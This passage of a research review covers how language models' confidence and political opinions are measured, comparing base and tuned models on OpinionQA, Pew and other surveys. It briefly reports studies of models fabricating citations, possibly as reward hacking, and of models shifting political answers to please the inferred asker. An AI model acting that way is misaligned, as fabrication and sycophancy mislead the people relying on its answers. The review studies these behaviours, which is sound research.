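which is true exactly when p is greater than t. With a target of 90%, a wrong answer costs nine points. A model that is 80% sure would lose one point on average by answering, so it should abstain. With a target of 50%, it would gain 0.6 points and should answer. They want established benchmarks to adopt this rule, because a few separate tests of hallucination would not outweigh all the tests that reward guessing.

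In reply, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense treat this proposal as compatible with their own, which is for every benchmark to report a calibration score beside its main score. Accuracy grading explains why a model answers when it should abstain, but not why it doesn't state its uncertainty, since "B, though I'm only 40% sure" can earn the same point as "B" on a multiple-choice test. A calibration score would cover that case, while the penalty affects only the decision to answer.

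*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) describes reinforcement learning that gave models some reward for answering "I don't know". Moderate rewards for this answer cut wrong answers significantly without severely reducing performance, particularly in larger models.

It is harder to show that the ordinary incentive caused the guessing in existing models. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) tested 12 open models from different training stages on 900 questions. The rate of fabricated citations was 4.8% in base models and 56.7% after post-training. If rewards had caused the models to fabricate, he expected the increase to be greatest where the incentive to fabricate was strongest, but it was not. He notes that instruction-following alone could explain the results, since a tuned model asked for citations will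 try to supply some.

### Stated confidence in recent frontier models

The 2026 measurements vary widely between models. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions and requested a probability with each answer. Some questions were practically unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Brier scores, 0.103, close to the 0.105 of a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question, so tuned models are not always overconfident.

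Five models scored worse than 0.1875, the score for random guessing at 25% confidence. A well-calibrated model can also score worse than 0.1875, but not worse than 0.25. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367.

On mathematical proof tasks, *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports expected calibration errors of 0.12 for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 and 0.13 for Claude Opus 4.5, the lowest of the models tested. GPT-5.2's error was only 0.008 when it gave the highest confidence rating.

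Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, had models answer 41 questions about synthetic financial documents, three times each. With only the relevant documents available, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol stated an average confidence of 98.5% and was right 83% of the time. It stated at least 90% confidence in every answer. Anthropic's Fable 5 did so for about four-fifths of its answers. Its average confidence in those answers was 94.5%, and 95% of them were right. The test is small. Its automatic grader also rejected some correct answers because of their format, so the gap between GPT-5.6-sol's confidence and its accuracy may be narrower. Both models are tuned, so how overconfident a model is may depend on how its developer tunes it.

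## How the spread of a model's political opinions is measured

Researchers compare the distribution of a model's answers to a political question with the answers people gave to the same question. They cannot compare the model's confidence with its accuracy, because political questions have no answer key. Santurkar and colleagues established this method with OpinionQA, the dataset on which text-davinci-003 gave its near-certain political answers. Many later studies use the method, but in several others researchers argue that it measures something other than opinion.

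### From a Pew survey to an answer distribution

The 1,498 questions come from 15 surveys that the Pew Research Center ran between 2017 and 2021 on its American Trends Panel, a standing group of about 10,000 people in the US. Each survey had between about 2,500 and 10,000 respondents. Santurkar and colleagues calculated the share who chose each option, both for the public as a whole and for 60 groups defined by traits such as party, age, income and religion. They used weights that correct for sampling bias.

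The dataset covers guns, abortion and immigration, but many of its questions are not political in the ordinary sense, such as how far people trust their partner with money or how often their voice assistant understands them. An average over all the questions is therefore a rough measure of political opinion. For some analyses, the researchers used only 500 questions on which groups often disagree.

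The basic prompt keeps Pew's order of options, and the researchers record the probability the model gives to each option's letter, as OpenAI did in its exam test. One question asks how much the ease of obtaining guns legally contributes to gun violence. When the prompt cast text-davinci-003 as a Democrat, its log probabilities were −0.6 for "a great deal", −0.8 for "a fair amount" and below −13 for the other two options. Taking exponentials gives probabilities of 0.55, 0.45 and almost zero, which already sum to nearly 1.

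Pew also records refusals. A refusal doesn't fit on a scale from "a great deal" to "not at all", so Santurkar and colleagues drop that option, rescale the rest to add up to 100%, and compare refusal rates separately. The rescaling also discards the probability the model gave to tokens other than the answer letters. The letters typically received at least 30% of the probability on average, and much more in the tuned models. For some base models, the measured opinion may therefore reflect less than half of the probability the model assigned to possible next tokens.

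### The representativeness score

To compare two distributions, Santurkar and colleagues use the 1-Wasserstein distance, the least total movement needed to turn one into the other. Moving all the probability by one option costs 1, and moving half of it by two options also costs 1. For options numbered from 1 to N, the distance is

$$\mathrm{WD}(D_1, D_2) = \sum_{k=1}^{N-1} \big|F_1(k) - F_2(k)\big|$$

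where F(k) is the share of answers at option k or earlier.

The Wasserstein distance was chosen because it takes the order of the answer options into account. Suppose everyone surveyed answers "a great deal". A model that always answers "a fair amount" is nearly right, while one that always answers "not at all" is as wrong as possible. The Wasserstein distance is 1 for the first model and 3 for the second, but measures that ignore order, such as the KL divergence, treat both as equally far from the public. The Wasserstein distance assumes that neighbouring options are equally far apart, and the researchers had to place hedging answers such as "neither" by hand, at the average of the other options.

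The representativeness score turns the distance into a similarity and averages it over the set of questions Q:

$$R_m = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{WD}\big(D_m(q),\, D_O(q)\big)}{N_q - 1}\right)$$

Here D_m is the model's answer distribution, D_O is the public's, and N_q is the number of options. A score of 1 means that the two distributions match perfectly, and 0 means that, on every question, all the model's answers are at one end of the scale and all the public's are at the other. Replacing D_O with the answer distribution of a group such as Democrats or people over 65 gives the model's score for that group.

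If people split 40/30/20/10 across a question's four ordered options, their cumulative shares at the first three options are 40%, 70% and 90%. A model that puts all its probability on the first option, the most popular one, has a cumulative share of 100% at each of these points, so its distance from people's answers is 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 1 and its score is 1 − 1/3, or 0.667. A model that gives every option 25% has a distance of 0.15 + 0.2 + 0.15 = 0.5 and scores 1 − 0.5/3, or 0.833.

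| Model's answers (A/B/C/D) | Score against the public | Entropy | Score against the most popular answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40/30/20/10 | 1 | 1.85 bits | 0.667 |
| 100/0/0/0 | 0.667 | 0 bits | 1 |
| 0/100/0/0 | 0.733 | 0 bits | 0.667 |
| 25/25/25/25 | 0.833 | 2 bits | 0.5 |
| 10/20/30/40 | 0.667 | 1.85 bits | 0.333 |

The uniform model gives each of the four answers equal probability whatever the question, yet it scores better than every model in the table except the perfect one. The model in the last row is as varied as the public but leans the opposite way, and it ties with the model that always answers A. So we cannot use the score alone to distinguish diverse opinions from noise, or a narrow range of opinions from a lean in the wrong direction.

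The entropy of a model's answers to a question is zero if the model always gives the same answer, and highest if it picks among the options at random with equal probability. High entropy alone is therefore not a sign of pluralism. A better test is whether the model's entropy is higher on questions where the public is more divided.

The last column shows another check by Santurkar and colleagues. They sharpened a group's answers with a temperature of 0.001, which puts almost all the weight on the group's most common answer, and scored the models against the result. The always-A model's score rises from 0.667 to 1, while the uniform model's falls from 0.833 to 0.5. From this check, they could tell that text-davinci-003 was reproducing the typical answer of liberals and moderates without the variety of views within those groups.

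### Spread, variety and direction

In a human survey, each person picks one option, so all the variety in the results comes from differences between people, whereas a model's answer distribution comes from a single prompt. Labat, Ollion and Yvon (2026) point out in *Polyglots or Multitudes?* that measuring one against the other assumes they are comparable.

Researchers who want something closer to a poll can have a model play many respondents, each with its own description, and pool the answers. The entropy of the pooled answers Y then splits into two parts:

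$$H(Y) = H(Y \mid R) + I(Y; R)$$

The pooled entropy of a model's answers is the sum of two parts. The first is the average entropy of the answers within one simulated respondent R. The second is the mutual information between the answer and R, which measures how much the answer depends on which respondent the model is simulating. Suppose 60 simulated respondents always answer A and 40 always answer D. The pooled entropy is 0.97 bits, all of it from differences between respondents. A model that split its answers 60/40 for every respondent would have the same pooled entropy, but all of it would come from variation within each respondent. Tuning could therefore remove the spread within each prompt and leave a model able to simulate a divided public, or it could remove the differences between respondents and leave the spread within each prompt.

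Researchers often measure a model's political direction, as distinct from the spread of its opinions, by computing its distance from Democrats and from Republicans on each question and counting how often Democrats are nearer. Suppose Democrats split 40/30/20/10 across options A to D and Republicans split 10/20/30/40. A model that always answers A has a distance of 1 from Democrats and 2 from Republicans. A model with a nearly uniform split of 28/26/24/22 has distances of 0.4 and 0.6. Both models count as closer to Democrats, so a high count doesn't measure how strong or varied a model's answers are.

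### Option order and random answers

The most damaging objection to OpinionQA is that many models may not be responding to the content of the questions. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023), Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner put 25 questions from the American Community Survey, a US census questionnaire, to 43 models. They varied the order of the answers but kept the letters labelling them in alphabetical order. All the models favoured particular letters, often A, and the preference was about as strong in tuned models as in base models.

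Averaging over the different answer orders removes this effect. Suppose a model gives the letter A a probability of 99% on a yes-or-no question, whichever answer is labeled A. In either order alone, the model looks almost certain of its answer, with an entropy of 0.08 bits. Averaged over both orders, yes and no each get 50% and the entropy is 1 bit, because the high probability was attached to the letter and not to either answer.

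After this averaging, base models of every size split their answers almost evenly across the options on nearly every question. The spread of people's answers differs far more between questions, since people divide about evenly by sex but mostly answer "no" when asked whether they gave birth in the past year. Tuned models varied more from question to question than base models did, but even GPT-4, the closest of them to the census, was nearer to it than to an even split on only six of the 25 questions.

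Census questions are an odd test, because a model has no sex or income to report. But Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also analysed the Pew surveys behind OpinionQA and found that the groups models seemed to represent best were those whose answers were closest to uniform. Under the formula, a uniform model scores 0.833 for a group that splits 40/30/20/10 and 0.943 for one that splits 30/27/23/20, so it appears to represent the second group better even though it favours no answer. This could explain some of the OpinionQA findings about which groups base models resemble.

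Santurkar and colleagues had anticipated part of the problem. They repeated their analysis with the options shuffled and with different instructions. Scores moved slightly, but the ranking of the models and the groups they resembled stayed largely the same. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they used only one shuffled order per question, which changes the answer that a preference for option A favours but does not average the preference out. And if the ranking of groups mostly reflects how evenly each group answers, it would persist after shuffling anyway.

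Labat and colleagues tested stability more thoroughly, with questions from the European Values Study that professional survey teams had already translated. They combined 120 orders of the five answer options, eight languages, two kinds of option label and three ways of ending the prompt (nothing, a space or a new line), giving 5,760 versions of each question. For each model, they recorded how often its most common answer came up. Chance would give about 20%, and they set the threshold for stability at 40%.

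Of more than thirty open models, seven passed, all of them instruction-tuned. The best, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, gave its most common answer 59% of the time, or 77% when the researchers merged "strongly agree" with "agree" and did the same for disagreement. Stability also depended on the question: the same model was almost unanimous on some and divided on others. Lerner and Yvon (2026), in *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, conclude from these results that surveys cannot assess the political bias of base models at all. (Yvon worked on both studies.)

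If a base model answers almost at random, its answer distribution is wide. A fall in entropy after tuning could then partly mean that the model has learned to respond to the question, rather than that its opinions have narrowed. Comparing the tuned model with people avoids this problem because it needs no base model. If a question divides the public and the tuned model's entropy is close to zero, its answer distribution is too narrow, provided the answer stays the same when the options are reordered.

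Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* They used GPT-4 to write and translate more than 8,000 questions on over 300 topics, then compared models' answers across paraphrases, related questions, languages and formats. Large models were at least as consistent as the 165 people who took the same kind of test. Base models were more consistent than tuned ones, which seems to directly contradict Labat and colleagues.

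Much of the conflict may come from differences in what each team measured. Labat and colleagues looked only at the top answer. Moore and colleagues measured the distance between whole distributions, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 to 1. If a model's answers change from 52/48 to 48/52, its top answer flips, but the divergence is only about 0.001. A base model that is close to uniform on every question would therefore look highly consistent by this measure. The results for large tuned models are better evidence that surveys can work, because those models often favour one side.

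### Forced choices and the person asking

Inferring a model's opinions from the probabilities it assigns to answer letters forces it to choose, even if it would have declined in conversation. *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2023) reports that GPT-4 declined to give an opinion on 52 of 62 political statements when asked directly. When required to give a multiple-choice answer, it responded directly about 80% of the time. In OpinionQA, tuned models assigned as little as 1–2% of their probability to refusing.

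Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, gave language models the Political Compass Test, an online quiz of 62 statements that places people on a left–right and a libertarian–authoritarian axis. The test has no neutral option, and ten of the twelve earlier studies that had given it to language models used prompts meant to force a choice. Without such a prompt, all ten models in the new study often gave invalid answers, and several gave no valid answers at all. Of 100 invalid answers sampled, 63 argued both sides, and a forced choice would have recorded each of these as a position.

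Increasing the pressure by adding "or I will lose my job" made some models comply and others stop answering, while both versions of GPT-4 resisted almost every attempt to pressure them. Small changes in wording also changed the answers. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when asked for its "view". Across ten near-identical phrasings, its position on the political compass varied by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump, though it always stayed in the left-libertarian quadrant.

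The survey method has defenders. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) keeps the Political Compass Test as a consistent and tractable way to compare many models, and cites evidence that the models lean the same way on other questionnaires. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, cites work by Sakhawat and colleagues in which the choice of model explained over 90% of the variation in results and the phrasing under 2%. Forced-choice surveys may therefore rank models reliably but estimate any one model's position poorly. Santurkar and colleagues call OpinionQA a probe rather than a benchmark, and leave open whether its results apply to conversation.

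Who appears to be asking can affect a model's answers more than how the question is worded. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six recent models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, 500 Pew questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ most. With no information about the asker, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 70–77% of questions. This fell to 14–43% when the asker said they were a conservative Republican and rose to 85–93% when the asker said they were a progressive Democrat.

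The researchers argue that models treat a survey question given without context as coming from a researcher who expects a liberal answer. When asked to guess which option the asker wanted to hear, the models chose the Democratic one 75% of the time. The researchers acknowledge that this guess may not be what drives the models' answers. The experiment does show that a single prompt is not enough to establish which way a model leans politically. It cannot measure the spread of a model's opinions, because its 30,990 responses amount to about one for each combination of question, model and condition, so each "distribution" is probably a single answer.

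### Essays, referendums and party texts

Röttger and colleagues recommend testing models on tasks people actually give them. They had GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B write texts such as blog posts and opinion pieces on each Political Compass statement, then used GPT-4 to classify each text as agreeing, disagreeing or neither. GPT-4's labels matched human annotators' labels on at least 99% of a sample. On about one statement in three, a model that mostly agreed in the multiple-choice format mostly disagreed in the texts it wrote. No statement showed the opposite shift, so some of the shift may reflect a tendency to agree with quiz statements rather than a change of ideology.

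Asking for essays is closer to ordinary use, but the positions models express are not much more stable. GPT-3.5 took opposite sides on 13 of the 62 statements depending on the kind of text requested, and Mistral did so on 10. The researchers still told both models to take a clear stance. They also used a temperature of zero, so they did not measure the spread of answers to a single prompt. To measure it, they would have to sample many essays from the same prompt and classify each one, much as Nakkiran and colleagues did with factual answers.

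Barmettler used real decisions instead of general questions. He gave 66 models the questionnaire from Smartvote, a Swiss service that matches voters with candidates, and then had nine leading models vote on 48 federal referendums using the official voter information. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the nine, refused almost every vote in the main test. On the questionnaire, most of the other eight agreed more with left-wing parties than with right-wing ones. On the referendums, most of them were closest to centre and centre-right parties. Claude Opus 4.6, however, was closest to the Green Liberals on both the questionnaire and the referendums.

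A model's agreement with a party is hard to interpret in these votes. Grok 4.20 voted no on 45 of the 48 proposals and Mistral Large on 40, at similar rates for progressive and conservative proposals. A model that rejects nearly everything will agree most with whichever party recommends "no" most often. GPT-5.4 matched the actual result in 47 of the 48 votes, but it may have seen many of those results in training. Each model gave only one yes-or-no answer per proposal, at a temperature of zero, so the votes can show the direction of its opinions but not their spread.

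Lerner and Yvon avoid asking questions altogether. They measure how well a model predicts texts by different parties, using perplexity:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(t) = 2^{-\frac{1}{L}\log_2 P(t)}$$

A model's perplexity on a text t is P(t)^(−1/L), where P(t) is the probability the model gives to the text and L is the number of tokens in it. A perplexity of 20 means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. The base version of Llama-3.1-70B had a perplexity of 17.7 on European Parliament speeches by the Socialists and Democrats and 21.7 on speeches by members outside any group.

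Perplexity can be measured equally well on base and tuned models, since neither has to understand a question format or choose a lettered answer. Tuning raised the two figures to 20.4 and 25.2, but the order of the parties hardly changed in any of the five pairs of models that Lerner and Yvon tested. However, perplexity measures how predictable a text is, and a party's speeches may be hard to predict because of their style, subjects or rarity in the training data. A model can also predict a party's manifesto well but reject its policies when asked about them.

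## What surveys of base and tuned models found

On OpinionQA, OpenAI's newest tuned model resembled the American public less than its older base model davinci did. Santurkar and colleagues got this result from nine models that differed in more than their tuning. Later researchers compared base models with their tuned versions and mostly found a narrower range of answers after post-training. Their results differ on which stage of post-training causes it.

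### The nine models on OpinionQA

The nine models had between 350 million and 178 billion parameters. They included four base models (ada and davinci from OpenAI, j1-grande and j1-jumbo from AI21 Labs) and tuned models from both companies.

None of the models represented the public well. Santurkar and colleagues also compared 60 demographic groups with the public as a whole, and every group was closer to it than any model was. Most models were about as far from the public as Democrats and Republicans are from each other on climate change. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, trained with RLHF, was less representative of the public than the base model davinci.

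The near-certain answers of text-davinci-003 help explain its low score, since people's answers vary far more, even within one party and on a subject as divisive as guns. The model gave the typical answers of liberals and moderates, and it assigned a probability of over 99% to approving of Joe Biden, which the researchers call close to a caricature of those groups. If they had compared only the most common answers, the model would have seemed highly representative of Democrats.

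The base models' answers were closest to those of people with lower incomes, moderates, Protestants and Roman Catholics, whereas the answers of OpenAI's tuned models were closest to those of liberal, well-educated people with high incomes. However, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues argued that base models may only seem to resemble certain groups because those groups' answers are the most evenly spread, so it is uncertain which groups the models matched before tuning. Every model, base or tuned, poorly matched certain groups, including widowed people, those over 65 and those who often attend religious services.

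AI21's tuned model, j1-grande-v2-beta, matched much the same groups as the base models, so tuning does not always move a model towards liberal and wealthy respondents. However, Santurkar and colleagues relied on what the companies had published, and they warn that j1-grande may also have had some instruction tuning, in which case the AI21 pair compares two tuned models.

The lean of OpenAI's models also varied by subject. On religion, both text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 were closest to conservatives, although OpinionQA has only 12 questions on that topic.

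Asking a model to answer as a member of a group only slightly improved how well it represented that group's opinions. The researchers tried this for 22 groups on 500 contentious questions, with three ways of describing the group, and kept whichever worked best. Every model except ada improved somewhat, but by a similar amount for all groups, so a model that had represented liberals better than conservatives continued to do so.

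Davinci and text-davinci-003 belong to different generations, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of RLHF or of post-training. Even text-davinci-002 is based on another model, code-davinci-002. Comparing text-davinci-002 with text-davinci-003 comes closest to testing RLHF, but Santurkar and colleagues know only that the later model is an "improved version" of the earlier one, and OpenAI may have made other changes too.

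Santurkar and colleagues also discuss an earlier study by Perez and colleagues, *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), which used contentious statements written by language models. In that study, models trained on human feedback often took left-leaning positions, for instance on gun rights. Santurkar and colleagues point out that this approach compares a model with the dominant view of a group. It can reveal a strong lean, but it can't show whether the model reproduces the disagreement within the group.

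### The same models before and after post-training

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, compared several base models with their tuned versions. They used GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of questions from multinational surveys, and measured the Jensen–Shannon distance between each model's answers and those of people in a given country. This distance is the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, and 0 means a perfect match. The figures are averages over five prompts:

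| Base model | Tuned version | US, base | US, tuned | Japan, base | Japan, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | Alpaca | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| LLaMA | Tulu | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 7B, tuned | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 13B, tuned | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Gemma 7B | Gemma 7B, tuned | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| davinci-002 | gpt-3.5-turbo | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.43 |

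In every row of the table, the tuned version was further from people than the base version was, and the results for Germany look the same. The tuned versions also had lower entropy. The American and Japanese publics are only 0.26 apart, so every model in the table, base or tuned, was further from both publics than the two publics are from each other.

The last row is the least reliable because OpenAI had withdrawn the original models, and Sorensen and colleagues could not confirm that davinci-002 is the base of gpt-3.5-turbo. On a separate test of 120 personality questions, the distance from people fell from 0.60 to 0.44 for that pair but rose for every other tuned model. The table also mixes training methods, so these comparisons measure the effect of post-training as a whole. Alpaca, which had only supervised fine-tuning, still moved, though much less than most of the others.

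Sorensen and colleagues do not report how an even split across the options would have scored, although base models often produce nearly even splits. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) includes that baseline. It also avoids option letters, so models cannot favour "A".

The test used 59 questions about the economy from a 2019 Pew survey. Each model gave open-ended answers, as if in an interview, and a second language model assigned each answer to one of Pew's four options. The researchers did this for the general public and for six groups, such as Republicans, very liberal people and Protestants. In a separate task, called estimation, they asked each model directly what percentage of people would choose each option.

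The table gives the total variation distance from the real answers, averaged over the public and the six groups. This distance is the share of answers that would have to change for the two distributions to match.

| Model | Sampled answers, base | Sampled answers, tuned | Direct estimate, base | Direct estimate, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
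| Olmo 3 32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

An even split scores 0.271 on this measure. The tuned models' sampled answers did much worse than that, and the base models' did about as well. The base models did better on the Wasserstein distance, which gives credit for choosing a neighbouring option, and beat the even split in 20 of 21 comparisons. So their answers seem to roughly match which end of the scale people favour, but they are not good substitutes for a poll.

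The tuned models ran at a higher temperature, 1.5, which should have made their replies more varied. Their replies were still 8 to 14 times as similar to one another as the base models' replies were, measured by shared word pairs.

Tuning widened the differences between the simulated groups, however. The base models' groups differed about 70% as much as the real groups did, and the tuned models' groups differed about twice as much as the real ones. A tuned model asked to play Republicans and then Democrats therefore tends to produce two sharply opposed groups with little disagreement within either. This resembles the caricatures that Santurkar and colleagues described in text-davinci-003.

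When asked to estimate percentages, two of the three tuned models did better than their base versions. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which the researchers tested only on this task, had an error of 0.142. A model can therefore give narrow sampled answers and still have information about public opinion. The study covers only economic questions, and its judging model agreed only moderately well with a human expert (a kappa of 0.66, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Like Sorensen and colleagues, Grief-Albert and colleagues measured post-training as a whole and did not determine which stage is responsible.

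### More neutral and two-sided answers

Tuning can also make a model's answers less varied by leading it to give the same balanced answer every time. In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024), researchers asked the base and chat versions of Llama 2 contested yes-or-no questions, sampled five responses to each question from each model, and sorted them into "yes", "no", "both" and "other". The base model mostly argued one side. Most of the chat model's responses presented both sides, and its five responses to a question were more alike.

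The chat model is narrower by the entropy measure, but a single response from it presents more points of view than one from the base model. Sorensen and colleagues call this Overton pluralism, where a response covers the range of reasonable answers. They contrast it with distributional pluralism, where a model gives each answer as often as a population does. A model can gain Overton pluralism while losing distributional pluralism, and tests that force a choice between option letters detect only the loss.

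Newer models show the same tendency. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) tests models' stances using politicians' social media posts. The share of neutral responses rose from 3.1% in the base version of Gemma 3 12B to 22.1% in the tuned version. It rose from 0% to 11.4% in the Llama pair and from 5.1% to 16.2% in the Qwen2.5 14B pair. These comparisons, too, can't separate the effect of preference tuning from that of the rest of post-training.

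Neutral answers also affect how consistent a model appears. Gemma's agreement score across prompts fell from 60.8% to 49.5% after tuning. With neutral and unsure responses excluded, the score was 67.8% before tuning and 68.2% after, so Gemma was no less consistent when it did take a side. Calculated the same way, Qwen's score rose from 63.0% to 70.3%.

### Supervised fine-tuning or preference tuning

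Some developers publish a checkpoint after each stage of post-training, so researchers can see after which one the variety disappears. Two studies of OLMo, a family of fully open models from the Allen Institute for AI, reached rather different conclusions.

In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told models exactly which distribution to produce, such as one answer 70% of the time and another 30%. They sampled 200 responses to each prompt and measured the total variation distance between the responses and the target distribution. *The One-Word Census* (2026) compared the one-word answers of 105 models and measured the entropy of those answers for the models with published checkpoints.

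| Stage | OLMo 2, distance from the target | OLMo 3.1 32B, entropy of one-word answers |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.236 | 5.88 bits |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.321 | 2.44 bits |
| After DPO | 0.411 | 2.18 bits |
| After further reinforcement learning | 0.442 | 2.15 bits |

DPO accounts for about 44% of the total change in the OLMo 2 column but only 7% in the other column. In Tülu 3, a third open series, DPO and reinforcement learning moved the one-word answers slightly away from those that other models favour.

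Some of the disagreement probably comes from the tasks. A base model asked for a single word may continue with other text instead of answering, so part of the large drop after supervised fine-tuning comes from learning to answer at all. Jang and colleagues checked this by comparing only the probabilities of plausible answers. In OLMo 3.1 32B, the most likely answer's share of that probability rose from 44% to 58% after supervised fine-tuning, a real but much smaller change. The researchers also warn that each training stage builds on the one before, so the figures show where the error accumulates but not what DPO would do on its own.

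Both studies and other evidence implicate supervised fine-tuning to some degree. Jang and colleagues found that the error rose from 0.20 to 0.45 after tuning in Mistral 7B, whose developer describes that tuning as supervised, with no RLHF. Additional training does not always cause the effect. When Alibaba continued to train Qwen2.5 on a huge amount of code, the resulting model matched the targets as well as the original (errors of 0.168 and 0.203), while the instruction-tuned version had an error of 0.540.

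Another test started with OLMo 2's base model and added the parameter change from supervised fine-tuning a quarter at a time. The error grew as more of the change was added, and it rose from 0.317 at the released model to 0.410 when the change was extended by another quarter. The prompt stayed the same throughout, so its format can't explain the result.

None of these tests used political questions. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) did, and showed that supervised fine-tuning can narrow a model's political answers when the examples are one-sided. The researchers fine-tuned a model on one group's answers to 345 political questions from Pew surveys and tested it on 374 others. The model's default answers collapsed towards that group's side, and it became harder to steer towards other perspectives. Ordinary training data are rarely so one-sided, so the result does not show that supervised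 fine-tuning narrowed the answers of any commercial model.

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) test preference tuning more directly in *Value Drifts*. They trained base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families with supervised fine-tuning, then with PPO, DPO or SimPO (a variant of DPO that needs no reference model). At each stage, the models answered 550 open-ended questions on 11 topics, answering each question five times, and GPT-4o judged whether each response supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral.

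Supervised fine-tuning had a large, early effect that depended on the training data. After training on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, the 3-billion-parameter Llama model was 38 percentage points more likely to be neutral on immigration. Most of that change came in the first tenth of training. When trained instead on Alpaca's synthetic instructions, the same model became 15 points more supportive of immigration and hardly more neutral.

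Bhatia and colleagues report that preference tuning on UltraFeedback, a standard dataset, then changed the models' positions much less. They attribute this to the preferred and rejected responses in such datasets, which usually take similar stances and so provide little training signal for favouring one stance over another. When they built a dataset in which the two responses differed in stance, preference tuning reshaped the models' positions.

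"Much less" slightly overstates the case for some of their own results. Supportive responses on climate change rose by 20 points with PPO and 27 with SimPO. Neutral responses fell by 5 to 24 points in all nine combinations of method and topic that they report for UltraFeedback, whereas *Whose Side Are You On?* found a general rise in neutrality. This fall suggests that the neutral tone of many tuned models may come from their supervised data.

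Bhatia and colleagues isolate the effect of preference tuning, including RLHF with PPO. But they average stances over all 50 questions on a topic, so a model that always supported immigration on half the questions and always opposed it on the other half would look evenly divided. The available comparisons of the spread of answers to a single political question isolate only the effect of post-training as a whole, and the experiments that separate its stages use other kinds of question, so nobody has yet shown how much of the political narrowing in a GPT-4-class model comes from RLHF.

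### GPT-4-class models and human variety

Outside researchers can show that the answers of tuned commercial models are too narrow, but they can't show why without access to the base versions.

*Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1, a successor to GPT-4, scored 0.709 for Democrats and 0.662 for Republicans on OpinionQA's measure of representativeness. The gap indicates a modest lean towards Democrats, but the scores alone do not show how varied the answers were.

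Most other researchers use simulated respondents. In an early example, *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT adopt a range of personas and compared the results with real public opinion. Jang and colleagues, who cite this work, note that simulated populations have a smaller effective sample size than the human ones they replace. A thousand simulated respondents provide only as much information as far fewer real ones, because their answers repeat each other. Li, Li and Qiu (2025) found similarly uniform survey answers from chatbots and suggest that the models favour the most common response.

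Jang and colleagues gave GPT-4o 100 OpinionQA questions, each with a five-point scale, and 100 personas defined by race, sex, age, education, income and party. The pooled answers had a total variation distance of 0.46 from Pew's survey answers, so nearly half of them would have to change to match the public. Personas copied from the people who had answered each question did no better, at 0.48. When they asked GPT-4o to state the public's distribution directly, the distance was 0.22.

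They also asked each of five personas 20 of the questions, 50 times per question. For 57% of the persona-question pairs, all 50 answers were the same. This is a problem because each persona represents everyone who shares its six traits, and those people disagree with each other. The repetition would be reasonable if a persona represented one person, since most people would also give the same answer each time.

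Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues had language models fill in the 2016 questionnaire of the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of US voters, one question after another. They then trained classifiers to tell the simulated respondents from the real ones, and the classifiers were right more than 99% of the time. Too little variety in the simulated answers is only one of many possible reasons for that accuracy.

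The lowest estimates of variety come from a November 2026 paper, *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive* (Fuentes-Jofre and Candia, 2026). It used choices that 1,991 Chileans, 843 French people and 434 Brazilians had made between pairs of policy proposals around their countries' elections. Open models from the Qwen3, Gemma 4 and Ministral 3 families were given the same 20 choices as each person, with a description of that person in the prompt.

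The researchers measured variety by fitting a two-dimensional map for each country. The map placed people and proposals so that their positions predicted the choices, which put people with similar preferences close together. The variance of the simulated people's positions was 0.4–6.2% of the human variance in Chile, 2.5–4.3% in Brazil and 8.6–10.5% in France. These figures depend on how the map is fitted, but the simulated variance was lower than the human variance in all 270 refits of the Chilean data.

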